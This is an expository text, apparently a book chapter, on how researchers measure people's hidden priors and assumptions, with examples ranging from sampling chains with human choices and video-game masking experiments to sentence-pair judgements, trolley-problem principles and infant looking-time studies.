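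Tiredness, which might have made people drift towards easy answers, is a poor explanation for the results. The questions on different topics were mixed together, yet each topic ended with its own distribution, usually similar to the real one.

These results rule out a small, fixed set of memories. But as Lewandowsky and colleagues admit, someone who had stored many cases and recalled a few different ones each time could behave just like the Bayesian model. An engineer who wants the distribution may not care which explanation is true. Lewandowsky and colleagues also admit that researchers can observe the prior and the way people turn it into answers only in combination. The records make their interpretation believable for life spans and films. Where there are no records, researchers have to assume that people sample from their posteriors, or find another way to check.

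### Choosing between two items

Iterated learning is a form of Gibbs sampling, an algorithm that statisticians already used. Gibbs sampling belongs to *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a family of methods for drawing samples from a probability distribution that is too complicated to work with directly. It repeatedly fixes some of the variables and draws the others. Griffiths and Kalish showed that a chain of learners does the same when each learner draws a hypothesis given the data, then data given the hypothesis.

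In another version of Markov chain Monte Carlo, the computer proposes a change to a current item, and a rule determines whether the change is accepted. In Adam Sanborn and Griffiths's *Markov chain Monte Carlo with People* (MCMCP), a person decides instead. She sees two stick-figure animals, for example, and picks the one that looks more like a giraffe. Her pick becomes the current item, and the computer pairs it with a new variation. After many choices, the figures she has picked should be a sample of what she thinks giraffes look like.

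This works if her choices follow the Barker acceptance rule, named after the physicist who used it in 1965. If the current item is *x* and the proposed one is *x′*, she must choose the new one with probability

$$P(\text{choose } x') = \frac{p(x')}{p(x) + p(x')}$$

where *p* is the probability she gives to each item as an example of the category. The computer must also be as likely to propose *x′* from *x* as *x* from *x′*. If one figure is three times as probable as another, she should choose it three times out of four. The chain then spends three times as long at the first figure, because three visits with a one-in-four chance of leaving balance one visit with a three-in-four chance.

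People may not choose this way. Someone who always picks the better figure will move to something like her ideal giraffe and stay there, so the chain won't show which other giraffes she would accept. Someone who picks the better figure more often than the rule requires, nine times out of ten, will produce a chain in which it appears nine times as often as the other instead of three times. From the choices alone, a researcher can't tell her apart from someone who follows the rule and thinks the figure is nine times as probable. This is the identifiability problem again, now in how people choose. Sanborn and Griffiths therefore also tested the method on artificial categories that they had taught people, for which they knew the right answer.

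Whether a chain recovers a prior or a likelihood depends on the question. The distribution of giraffe shapes is a prior for someone who expects to see a giraffe but hasn't yet. For someone who sees an animal and has to name it, the same distribution is the likelihood. A chain about giraffe shapes does not measure how often the person expects animals to be giraffes.

Each choice between two items gives little information, so chains can be slow, and it can take many small steps to get from a poor example to a good one. Even so, Jay Martin, Griffiths and Sanborn found in 2012 that MCMCP needed fewer trials than an older method to recover what people thought happy and sad faces looked like. The older method infers a category from people's responses to randomly varied pictures.

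Peter Harrison and colleagues dealt with this in 2020 by giving people a slider, in a method they called *Gibbs Sampling with People*. Suppose the task is to find the colour that best fits the word "lavender". One person adjusts only the hue, the next adjusts only the brightness, and so on, each starting from the colour the last person left. Each person chooses among many values, and the colour can move a long way in one step. The method clearly outperformed MCMCP in a direct comparison, and the researchers went on to use it for musical chords, emotional tones of voice and faces.

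The slider method still relies on the assumption about choices. To sample a distribution, people have to leave the slider at each position in proportion to its probability, not always at the best one. Harrison and colleagues made use of this by having several people make the same adjustment and passing on a combined answer, which moved the chain towards the best examples and showed less of the variation. This is useful for finding the most typical lavender, but less useful for finding which other shades people would accept.

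### PriorProbe

Yeung and Griffiths, among others, have used iterated learning to study priors, but the experimenter normally has to supply the likelihood that generates each new question. If it differs from the participant's own, the chain can settle on the wrong prior. MCMCP doesn't need the experimenter's likelihood, but in a task like naming expressions it recovers what each category looks like, not how often people expect it. *PriorProbe* (Yan, Chater and Sanborn, 2026) combined the two methods to measure one person's prior over seven emotional expressions: happy, surprised, sad, angry, disgusted, afraid and neutral.

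The procedure alternates between two kinds of trial. In a *face trial*, the participant sees a label such as "happy" and two computer-generated faces of the same person, and picks the face that fits the label better. In a *categorisation trial*, she sees the face she has just picked and two labels, and picks the label that fits better. That label goes into the next face trial. Each kind of choice should follow the Barker rule. The participant makes both kinds of choice, so the faces come from her own idea of what each emotion looks like.

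The faces varied along 16 dimensions of expression, and a purely random search would have taken too long. Yan and colleagues therefore used ResEmoteNet, a neural network trained to recognise expressions, to propose plausible faces and labels. If the network proposed the current label, the chain moved on without asking the participant.

These proposals biased the record because labels that the network favoured came up more often. Yan and colleagues corrected for this by *reweighting*, dividing the count of each recorded label by the probability that the network had given it for that face. If the network gave "happy" a probability of 0.8 and "surprised" 0.1, a record of "happy" would count as 1.25 and a record of "surprised" as 10. The correction is right on average, but a few records of unlikely labels can have a large effect on the estimated prior.

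Fifty-five people each completed 1,000 trials, then said which of the seven emotions each of 65 photographs of celebrities showed. To bring out differences between people, Yan and colleagues had picked photographs that ResEmoteNet classified with low confidence, giving every label a probability below 0.25.

To predict a person's answers, they multiplied the network's probability for each label by that person's prior probability for it. Suppose the network gives "afraid" 0.24 and "surprised" 0.20, and the person's prior gives "afraid" 0.10 and "surprised" 0.20. The products are 0.024 and 0.040, so the prediction changes from "afraid" to "surprised".

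The network alone predicted 23.9% of people's answers, compared with 14.3% expected from guessing. Individual priors raised this to 37.1%, or from about 16 of the 65 photographs to about 24. Predictions improved for 49 of the 55 people. Individual priors also helped more than either the participants' average prior or a prior based on how common each emotion was in 51,216 labelled photographs. The correlation between the network's confidence and people's own rose only from 0.119 to 0.167.

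The added priors did little harm on ordinary photographs, which is how a prior should behave when the evidence is clear. On a standard test of 3,589 faces, the combined model averaged 76.9% accuracy, about one percentage point below the network's published score. The priors alone scored 14.0%, no better than guessing.

It is less certain that these numbers measure what people expect to see. Someone who says "neutral" whenever she is unsure will probably do so in both tasks, whether because she expects neutral faces or because it feels like a safe answer. Yan and colleagues did not compare their priors with a simple count of how often each person used each label on a few dozen other faces, so it is unclear how much the long procedure adds. The multiplication also isn't quite Bayes' rule, because the network's probabilities already reflect how common each emotion was in its training pictures.

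Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested people on only 65 photographs and did not check whether people would give the same answers twice. The experiment took an hour and a half per person, so they recommend the method for important decisions rather than everyday ones. Still, the individual priors predicted answers in a new task that used real faces instead of generated ones.

### Whose prior the chain recovers

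The proof that a chain of human judgements produces samples from a prior requires everyone in the chain to have the same prior, and in most populations they don't. PriorProbe avoids this problem by using a separate chain for each person.

In 2018 Danielle Navarro and colleagues showed with simulations and an experiment that a chain that mixes people with different priors often doesn't settle on the average prior. The people with the most extreme priors can have more than their share of influence, and the result may match neither the average prior nor any individual's.

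In the dog example, suppose that friendly dogs now wag at 90% of meetings and unfriendly ones at 10%, so each report is more informative. Half the people in the chain have no opinion about dogs in general and start with a 50% chance that a dog is friendly. The other half are dog lovers and start at 99%. The average prior is 74.5%, but if each listener is equally likely to come from either half, the chain settles at about 85%. Dog lovers usually decide that the dog is friendly even when they hear that it didn't wag. People with no opinion mostly believe the report they hear, so they often pass on what the dog lovers decided.

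A researcher who took that 85% as the prior of a typical person would be wrong about everyone. Running more chains wouldn't help, because they would all settle at the same figure. The function-learning experiment has this weakness, since each student's answers went to a different student. A preference that nearly everyone shares should still show up despite the mixing. Running the whole chain within one person avoids the problem, as long as she doesn't remember her earlier answers well enough to repeat them. Researchers can then pool the results into whatever groups of people they want to compare.

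Nori Jacoby and Josh McDermott ran such chains with musical rhythms in 2017. A listener heard a short repeating rhythm with random gaps between the sounds and tried to reproduce it. The computer then played back the listener's version as the next rhythm to reproduce. After a few rounds, the rhythms had drifted towards simple ratios between the gaps, such as 1:1:2 (short, short, long).

Jacoby and McDermott got consistent results when people reproduced the rhythms in a different way, which suggests that the prior doesn't just reflect which rhythms are easier to tap. The recovered prior also correctly predicted how well listeners could tell similar rhythms apart, the kind of check that Stocker and Simoncelli wanted for the slow-speed prior. The results were different when people repeated spoken phrases, so the preference for some rhythms seems to be at least partly about music.

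American musicians and non-musicians had similar priors. The Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon, also favoured simple ratios, but their preferences among those ratios differed from the Americans'. In 2024 a much larger team led by Jacoby repeated the experiment with 39 groups in 15 countries. Every group favoured some rhythms with simple ratios, but the strength of each preference varied between groups and often reflected the local music.

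So there may be no single human prior for rhythm, even if all the priors have something in common. The common part doesn't have to be innate, because people everywhere hear music, and music everywhere may contain many simple ratios. University students and online participants tended to resemble American listeners more than other groups from their own countries did, so a study that relied on them would have made the world's rhythm priors look more alike than they are.

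## Exposing hidden assumptions by changing one thing in a task

Chains of judgements suit things that vary by degree, such as the gaps in a rhythm. But a researcher often first needs to know whether people rely on an assumption at all. A simple way to find out is to change only the feature of a task that the assumption concerns and see whether people behave differently.

Suppose visitors keep pulling on a door that they should push. If the owner replaces its handle with a flat plate and they start pushing, they had presumably been assuming that handles are for pulling. The owner learns this without asking anyone. But if the owner also left the door ajar that day, the visitors may be pushing because they can see which way it opens. Experiments on video games, grammar and morality all use this logic, and in each the researchers have to check that they haven't also changed something else that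 could explain the result.

### A video game with its clues hidden

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much players rely on what they already know. They designed a game in which the player climbs ladders between platforms, avoids spikes and a pink monster, and takes a key to a door. They told people to finish quickly, but not what the goal was. To block particular assumptions, they then made other versions, mostly by redrawing the game, and kept the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, because anyone who had finished one would know how to finish the others.

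| Version | Assumption it blocks | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain coloured blocks | Keys open doors, spikes hurt | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Dangers drawn as treats, useful things drawn as dangers | The same, but now misleading | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | Things that stand out are worth exploring | 7.7 | 20.2 |
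| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | You can see where to stand and climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder drawn differently | Things that look alike behave alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Normal-looking ladders that need a zigzag of key presses | Pressing "up" climbs a ladder | 3.6 | 6 |
| All the visual clues hidden at once | Everything people assume from the picture | 20 | 40 |

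In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 players did so when plain blocks replaced the pictures. Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes, slowed people down more than plain blocks did, so players must have been acting on what the pictures meant.

Rotating the screen so that things fell sideways raised the average time to about 3 minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys. Hiding every visual clue made the game so hard that many people gave up, and the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep people playing. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the game. The 20-minute average for this version is probably too low, because it presumably leaves out the people who gave up, and nobody was allowed to play for more than 30 minutes.

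Dubey and colleagues ranked the assumptions by how much harder the game became without them. The idea that distinct objects are worth exploring ranked first, followed by the idea that similar things behave alike, then knowledge of what objects mean and what one can do with them, and last, knowledge of how to operate particular objects. They also noticed that infants seem to acquire these assumptions in roughly the same order.

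The ranking is less secure than the individual results. A game can't hide where the objects are without also hiding what they are, so the version with decoys blocks two assumptions at once. The similarity version has the same problem, because it also hides where to stand and climb. Hiding the meanings added 2.5 minutes and the decoys added another 3.4, which agrees with the ranking. But hiding the meanings multiplied the time by 2.4, while the decoys multiplied it by only another 1.8, which reverses the order. The experiment doesn't show whether minutes or multiples are the right measure.

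Redrawing the game might also have made it harder to see. To check this, Dubey and colleagues tested a program that started with no knowledge of the world and learned by trial and error. They gave it versions of a smaller game, because the full game was too hard for such programs at the time. The program did about as well with plain blocks, decoys or confusing textures as with the original pictures. But when every platform and ladder looked different, it needed nearly twice as many actions. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the program's neural network, which applies the same pattern detectors to every part of the picture and so has a built-in assumption about similarity.

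That is plausible, but it means the check doesn't rule out that the similarity version was harder for other reasons. Even for the other versions, it shows only that clutter didn't slow this program. A person may still have trouble picking out a ladder against a busy background, regardless of what she assumes about ladders.

In another small game, players missed rewards because of their assumptions. A robot could walk straight to a princess, which ended the game, or first wander through space that looked empty but contained hidden rewards. The 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and went directly to her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

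Programs that learn a game from scratch are still slow. In *Language and Experience* (2025), the median person solved 9 of 10 unfamiliar games within ten lives, while a standard learning program did not finish any levels. Language models now come closer to human performance. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 people with eight models that reason in writing before they act, using games whose objects appeared only as colours. Most of the models needed about as many moves as people did to win a level for the first time. People solved 75% of the levels and the best model solved 65%, though they played under different limits.

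Each model, however, received a written list of the coloured objects and their positions, and a general description of how such games work. As in Dubey and colleagues' version with plain blocks, only the objects' meanings were hidden. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the models could manage without the assumption that Dubey and colleagues ranked first.

Researchers can also use masking to find out what a machine relies on. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) uses a model trained on images and text to score a learning program's past experiences, so that the program practises more on the useful ones. The researchers changed only the pictures that the model saw, for instance by drawing keys as lava. The program then learned more slowly and succeeded less often, although its own view of the game had not changed. The model had evidently been using what keys and doors mean, or at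 least what they normally look like.

### Pairs of sentences

Linguists look for the rules of a language by comparing two sentences that differ in one respect and asking speakers which sounds better. English speakers can usually leave out "that" after "think", so "I think Ben saw Anna" and "I think that Ben saw Anna" are both fine. But these two questions are not equally good:

- Who do you think saw Anna?
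- Who do you think that saw Anna?

Many speakers find "Who do you think that saw Anna?" clearly worse than "Who do you think saw Anna?", though few could say why. Each further example rules out an explanation that fitted the earlier ones. "Who do you think that Anna saw?" sounds much better, so questions of this kind can contain "that", and the trouble seems to arise only when the question asks who did the seeing. "The man that saw Anna" is also fine, which rules out a general ban on putting "that" directly before a verb.

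One rule is that speakers can't ask about the subject of a clause introduced by "that". Yet many speakers accept "Who do you think that, after all these years, still loves Anna?", which breaks this rule. Linguists have studied the pattern for decades and still disagree about what explains it.

Speakers who make these judgements report how a sentence sounds, not which rule it breaks. Schütze and Sprouse (2011) compare this to reporting how bright a light is or how much something hurts. The linguist treats the reports as data and still has to explain them. The method avoids the invented reasons that Nisbett and Wilson found because nobody asks the speakers for reasons.

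Linguists have mostly relied on their own judgements and those of a few colleagues, and their theories may bias these judgements. Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments*, tested how much this matters. They drew 150 pairs of sentences (149 after one turned out to repeat another) at random from ten years of *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal, and used eight versions of each pair with different words. Of the 936 ordinary speakers of American English they recruited, a third chose the better sentence in each pair, and the rest rated sentences one at a time.

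When people chose between two sentences, the majority agreed with the published judgement on 145 of the 149 pairs. Counting only statistically reliable preferences, Sprouse and colleagues estimated agreement at about 95%, with a margin of error of just over five percentage points. Other combinations of task and statistical test gave figures from 85% to 99%.

In a few cases the public clearly disagreed with the linguists. One article treated "There is likely to appear a man" as better than "There is likely a man to appear", but participants consistently preferred the second. Another treated "That John likes Mary Jane didn't believe" as acceptable and the same sentence without "that" as unacceptable. Participants showed no clear preference, probably because they disliked both. Sprouse and colleagues add that agreement doesn't prove a judgement right, since the same confusion could mislead both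 linguists and the public.

Mahowald and colleagues replicated the result in English in 2016 and found that the differences ranged from very large to nonexistent, according to *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments* in FORRT's atlas of replications. In *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages* (2018), Linzen and Oseki warn that published judgements about other languages may be less reliable. They also think it unnecessary to retest uncontroversial contrasts. If many of the 149 pairs were uncontroversial, the 95% figure is weaker evidence about the disputed pairs on which theories depend.

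A crowd's preference is also weak evidence about any one speaker. Schoenmakers (2025), in *How a Simple Increase in the Number of Items*, examined experiments on *islands*, parts of a sentence that are hard to ask about, as in "What do you wonder whether Ben bought?". These experiments measured individual speakers with only moderate reliability. Using six sentences of each type made the measurements more precise.

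### Three principles in moral judgement

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, applied the same method to moral judgements, but also asked people to explain them. They wrote pairs of stories to test three principles:

- *Action*: causing harm is worse than allowing the same harm to happen.
- *Intention*: harming someone as a means to a goal is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect.
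- *Contact*: harming someone by touching them is worse than doing the same harm without touching them.

In one set of stories, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge, so that his body slows the boxcar. Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, but lets him fall. Frank pushes the man off by hand. Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track and also drops a man onto that track. Evan's story differs from Jeff's in action, from Frank's in contact and from Dennis's in intention, because Dennis would save the five even if the man weren't there.

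On a website, 332 people rated what each character did, from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The average ratings differed significantly in the predicted direction for 17 of the 18 pairs. Many of the differences were small. In five of the six pairs that tested intention, the average ratings differed by half a point or less.

The researchers then showed people up to five pairs of stories that those people had judged differently, as a principle predicted, and asked them to justify the different judgements. A justification counted as sufficient if it named a real difference between the stories that could explain the judgements.

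| Share of justifications in which the person | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a sufficient reason | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Was unsure how to justify the difference | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied any moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Claimed a mistake or added facts to the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

These are percentages of justifications, since one person could give several. A justification could also fall under more than one heading. Of the sufficient reasons, 95% named the principle that the pair was testing.

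People who had judged by intention usually couldn't say so. Some said they must have clicked the wrong button, or assumed, contrary to the story, that nobody would get hurt. People gave such explanations for 9% of the intention and contact pairs they had judged but only 5% of the action pairs, whereas ordinary slips should have been equally common for all three principles.

Most people could name contact as the difference between the stories, but some then decided that it shouldn't matter. One wrote, "I guess I was fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive". People saw the two stories side by side when they wrote their justifications, so they could have spotted the difference only then. Cushman and colleagues therefore consider their method better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at proving it. The figure for intention may also be low partly because it is hard to notice, in two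 long and similar stories, whether a death is a means or a side effect.

In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) studied the distinction between means and side effects in a large online sample and found that responses varied little with gender, age, education, ethnicity or religion. However, people who choose to take a moral test online may resemble one another in other ways. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality*, how much people care about intentions compared with outcomes seems to depend on the person and the context, and some scholars consider it a major difference between cultures.

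### An unconscious moral grammar

Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, proposed that people judge such stories by rules they cannot state, much as they judge whether sentences are grammatical. On his account, the mind first works out what each person did, what it caused, and which effects the person intended. It then applies rules like those in law. One forbids intentional battery, which is roughly deliberate harmful contact without consent. Another, the principle of double effect, can permit a harmful act if the harm is only a side effect, the good outweighs it, and there is no better way to achieve the good.

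These rules forbid what Frank and Evan do, because both use the man's body to slow the boxcar. They can permit what Dennis does, because the man's death contributes nothing to saving the five. The rules also apply to stories that nobody has heard before, which is Mikhail's main reason for thinking that people have a grammar and not just a memorised list of right and wrong acts.

Mikhail also argues that children receive too little moral instruction to learn all this, so part of it must be innate. Cushman and Greene (2011) report that some of the patterns are in place by early childhood, which fits Mikhail's view but doesn't establish it, since young children may have learned them. In *Is morality innate*, Prinz (2007) finds the evidence for innate morality unpersuasive.

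### When several rules fit, or none does

The main objection to these inferences is that a pattern in judgements can fit several rules, or come from something that isn't a rule. For example, people judge Frank more harshly than Dennis, but Frank both touches the man and uses him as a means, so comparing their stories doesn't show which difference matters. Evan uses the man as a means without touching him. On average, people rated Frank 1.07 points below Evan, and Evan 0.50 below Dennis, so contact seems to account for about two thirds of the gap between Frank and Dennis.

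But Frank both touches the man and shoves him. The contact principle fitted the stories of Frank and Evan because they don't separate the two. In 2009 Joshua Greene and colleagues added a version in which someone pushes the man off the bridge with a pole. Only about a third of people approved, roughly as many as approved of pushing him by hand, while about six in ten approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch. The important difference seems to be whether the killer uses the force of his own muscles.

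Further contrasts can exclude any rule that makes a wrong prediction, but they can't show that the surviving rule is in people's heads. Cushman and colleagues accept this, and call a factor a principle if changing it consistently changes people's judgements, whatever the mechanism. Greene thinks the mechanism is a conflict between an emotional reaction to certain kinds of harm and more deliberate reasoning, such as counting the lives saved. On that account, people don't need a hidden rule about double effect to make these judgements.

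Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between acting and not acting, and between means and side effects, also influence non-moral judgements. They present evidence that these judgements help produce the moral ones. For instance, people may have a general way of deciding what someone caused or intended, and condemn harm more when they think someone caused it on purpose. Their moral judgements would then fit Mikhail's rules even though they had no special rule for morality.

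Grammar has the same difficulty. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" breaks no rule that most linguists recognise, but hardly anyone can follow it. People might dislike island sentences because these also overload memory. If so, people with better memories should mind them less. Jon Sprouse, Matt Wagers and Colin Phillips looked for this relationship in 2012 and didn't find it, which is evidence against the memory explanation. They compared speakers because another pair of sentences might have differed in difficulty as well as in grammar.

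An average can also follow a principle that many individuals don't. If half the participants cared only about contact and the other half only about intention, the average ratings would reflect both. Some people's judgements also depend on the order in which they read the stories. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order affected even professional philosophers' judgements, as well as which general principles they endorsed afterwards. A fixed rule applied to each story separately would give the same verdict in any order, so something else must affect the judgements.

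The choice of rule matters even if a machine only has to predict people's judgements, because the machine may face a case where the rules give different answers. A machine using the contact principle would wrongly predict that people find pushing with the pole much more acceptable than pushing by hand. If a machine uses a rule to decide how to act, it can go wrong even when the rule predicts people's judgements perfectly, because some of the people who judged by contact rejected the principle as soon as they noticed it.

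## Finding early knowledge in infants who cannot speak

Comparing two sentences or two stories works only with people who can follow them. Psychologists apply much the same logic to babies by showing them two events that differ in one respect and timing how long they look at each. A four-month-old has had no schooling and understands almost no words, so any expectations she has about objects or people don't depend on language, and she can use them to learn other things later.

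This knowledge may still depend on experience, because a four-month-old has spent hundreds of hours watching things move. Researchers can't control what babies see from birth, but they can with chicks. In 2011 Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara raised newly hatched chicks with a single object, which the chicks came to follow as they would a hen. When the object disappeared behind one of two screens, the chicks looked for it behind the screen that was big enough to hide it, although they had never had a chance to learn how screens hide things. So at least some birds need very little experience to expect a hidden object to keep taking up space.

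### The violation-of-expectation method

*Violation of expectation* is a method that takes longer looking at an event as a sign that the event was unexpected. According to Stahl and Kibbe (2022), researchers have used it in thousands of studies. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. The baby watches an event several times. In *familiarisation*, every baby sees it the same number of times. In *habituation*, the experimenter repeats it until the baby's looking time falls, typically to half of what it was at first.
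2. The baby then sees two new events, one after the other. One fits the assumption that the researchers are testing, and the other violates it. Half the babies see the violation first.
3. An observer, ideally one who doesn't know which event is showing, times how long the baby looks. The trial usually ends when the baby has looked away for two seconds.
4. If babies look longer at the violation on average, the researchers conclude that they expected something else.

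Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe a well-known example from 1992. Babies aged two and a half months saw a ball roll down a ramp and behind a screen, towards a wall. When the screen lifted, the ball was resting either against the near side of the wall or on the far side, as if it had gone through. The babies looked longer when it was on the far side.

But babies also look longer at anything that seems new. Careful experimenters therefore try to make the two events equally new, or to make the expected event newer so that a preference for novelty would work against their prediction.

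### A drawbridge, some dolls and a teddy bear

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that babies younger than about eight or nine months don't understand that hidden objects still exist, because babies that young don't search for a toy under a cloth. Renée Baillargeon's 1987 drawbridge study tested this without requiring babies to search.

Babies aged about four and a half months watched a screen that lay flat on a table, swung up and away from them, and came down flat on the other side. Once they were used to it, the experimenter put a box where the rising screen would hide it. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the box, after turning 112 degrees. In the impossible event, it turned the full 180 degrees, as if the box had vanished. The babies looked longer at the impossible event, even though they were already used to that movement. Without a box, they showed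 no such preference. Babies a month younger gave the same result only if they had quickly lost interest in the moving screen.

In a 1992 study, Karen Wynn tested a few dozen five-month-olds on arithmetic. One group saw a doll on a small stage. A screen came up to hide it, a hand placed a second doll behind the screen, and the screen dropped to reveal either two dolls or one. Another group saw two dolls at the start, and the hand took one away. Both groups looked longer at the wrong number. The babies might have expected only "more than one" doll after an addition, so Wynn showed another group either two or three dolls after one plus one. This group also looked longer at the wrong number, three.

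Amanda Woodward's 1998 study tested whether babies see a reach as directed at a goal. Babies of five and nine months repeatedly saw a hand reach for a ball on the left rather than a teddy bear on the right. The experimenter then swapped the toys, and the hand reached either right for the ball or left for the bear. The babies looked longer when it reached for the bear, even though that movement was more like the one they had seen before. Woodward concluded that they had expected the hand to keep reaching for the ball. Babies didn't show this preference when a rod made the same movements, so they seemed to treat a hand differently from a moving object.

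### Core knowledge

Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist now at Harvard, has proposed that findings like these come from a few separate systems, which she calls *core knowledge*. On this theory, the systems are inborn, people share them with many other animals, and adults keep them for life. Each deals with one kind of thing and makes only a few assumptions about it. The version she published with Katherine Kinzler in 2007 has four main systems, the same four that Chollet's list covers:

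- *Objects* hold together, move along unbroken paths, don't pass through one another, and affect one another only by contact. Infants can keep track of about three at once.
- *Agents* act to reach goals and use efficient means.
- *Number* lets infants compare, add and subtract collections, but only roughly. At six months they can tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12.
- *Space* represents the shape of the surroundings by distance and direction, which helps a person or animal to find its way.

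Spelke and Kinzler also suggested a fifth system, for recognising possible social partners. Spelke's 2022 book *What Babies Know* describes six systems, because it splits the system for space into one for places and one for the shapes of objects, and includes one for social beings.

These assumptions are much more general than the experiments behind them. A baby who looks longer at a screen passing through a box has responded to one screen and one box. To conclude that she assumes solid things never pass through one another, researchers need similar results from many other events, and they need to know that she looked longer because the event was impossible.

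### What longer looking means

In *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, Paulus (2022) answered "not anymore", arguing that the method requires too many questionable assumptions. One problem is that babies don't always prefer what is new. If they haven't finished taking something in, they may look longer at what is familiar, so a critic can often explain a result as a preference for either the new or the familiar.

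In 2002, Leslie Cohen and Kathryn Marks did this for Wynn's study. In Wynn's first experiment, the wrong answer was always the number of dolls the baby had seen at the start, one before the addition and two before the subtraction. A baby who liked familiar displays would look longer at the wrong answer without doing any arithmetic. The babies who looked longer at three dolls than at two may simply have liked seeing more dolls.

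Woodward's study has a similar gap. There are four ways to combine the old and new toys with the old and new paths, and she showed babies only two. Sirois, Brisson and colleagues (2023), in *The pupil collaboration*, showed all four to 30 nine-month-olds. Looking times depended mainly on whether the hand took its familiar path, whichever toy it grabbed. If babies look longer at familiar paths, they will produce Woodward's result without knowing anything about goals. This makes her original two-event comparison much less convincing. But it doesn't explain why her babies responded differently to the rod, and other researchers have found the effect with many kinds of agent and action.

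Sirois and colleagues also show how much a result can depend on the analysis. They gave seven teams their recordings of the babies' pupils, which widen when a person is surprised or thinking hard. Two teams found no significant effects, and the other five disagreed about which effects there were. The teams had made different choices about which babies and trials to leave out and what to count as a pupil's normal size. Measuring looking time is simpler, but researchers still have to decide when a look has ended and which babies were too fussy to include.

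The best evidence that babies respond to more than appearances comes from *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 76 studies of what babies expect of objects and agents. The studies included 1,899 babies aged 3 to 12 months, an average of only 25 per study, so critics had reason to worry about chance results.

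Kunin and colleagues measured the effect of novelty by how much longer babies looked at the expected test event than at the last familiar one. In the same studies, they measured the effect of violated expectations by how much longer babies looked at the unexpected event than at the expected one.

| | Novelty | Violated expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Extra looking time | 1.7 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
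| Standardised size of the effect | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Studies in which the effect was above zero | 49 of 76 | 62 of 76 |
| Larger in studies that used habituation | Yes | No |
| Smaller in older babies | No | Yes |

If babies looked longer at both new sights and unexpected events because they noticed visual changes, the same factors should strengthen or weaken both effects, but they didn't. Within the habituation studies, babies who quickly lost interest in the repeated event looked longer than other babies at a new sight, but not at the unexpected event. Whether the expected event looked newer than the unexpected one also made no detectable difference.

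Some weak or negative results appear to have gone unpublished. Correcting for this lowered the effect of violated expectations to 0.23 by one method and 0.17 by another, both small but above zero. The analysis makes it unlikely that noise or a preference for novelty explains the whole literature. It doesn't show that any particular study's result is real, or that the babies in each study were using the assumption the researchers had in mind.

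Babies also act on what surprises them. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson let 11-month-olds play with a toy that had just appeared to do something impossible. Babies who had seen it pass through a wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen it float tended to drop it. Mere interest in the toy would not explain why their tests matched the violation they had seen. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The violation-of-expectation paradigm*, similarly think that surprise prompts babies to revise their working model of the world. Liu, Lydic and Mei (2024) found that adults' brain responses to such events are not purely visual, though adult brains are weak evidence about babies' brains.

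### Helpers and hinderers

The most famous finding about babies' social judgement has replicated poorly. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies aged six or ten months a shape with eyes struggling to climb a hill. One character pushed it up, and another pushed it back down. They reported that 26 of the 28 babies reached for the helper when an experimenter held out both characters. Many people took this as evidence that moral judgement begins before anyone could have taught it.

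Later attempts gave mixed results. In a related study, puppets helped or hindered another puppet that was trying to open a box, and 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) twice failed to replicate this result in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) repeated the hill experiment using animations, with detailed advice from Hamlin. Half of the babies, 16 of 32, reached for the helper.

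ManyBabies, a consortium of more than 800 researchers that includes Hamlin, then ran the hill experiment in 37 laboratories. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports the results. The laboratories tested 1,018 babies between five and a half and ten and a half months old and got usable data from 567. Of the babies who saw the climber helped and hindered, 49.3% chose the helper. In a comparison condition, the characters pushed an inanimate object, and 55.9% of babies chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

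The consortium had to exclude 44% of the babies it tested, under rules it had published in advance. A laboratory that instead decides case by case which babies to exclude could easily change the result of a study with 16 babies without meaning to.

Defenders answer that the hill may be a poor way to show helping. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) used a puppet show in which one puppet returns a lost ball and another takes it away. The babies, tested over Zoom, looked more at the puppet that returned the ball. Woo and colleagues also cite meta-analyses that find an overall preference for helpers despite the failed replications.

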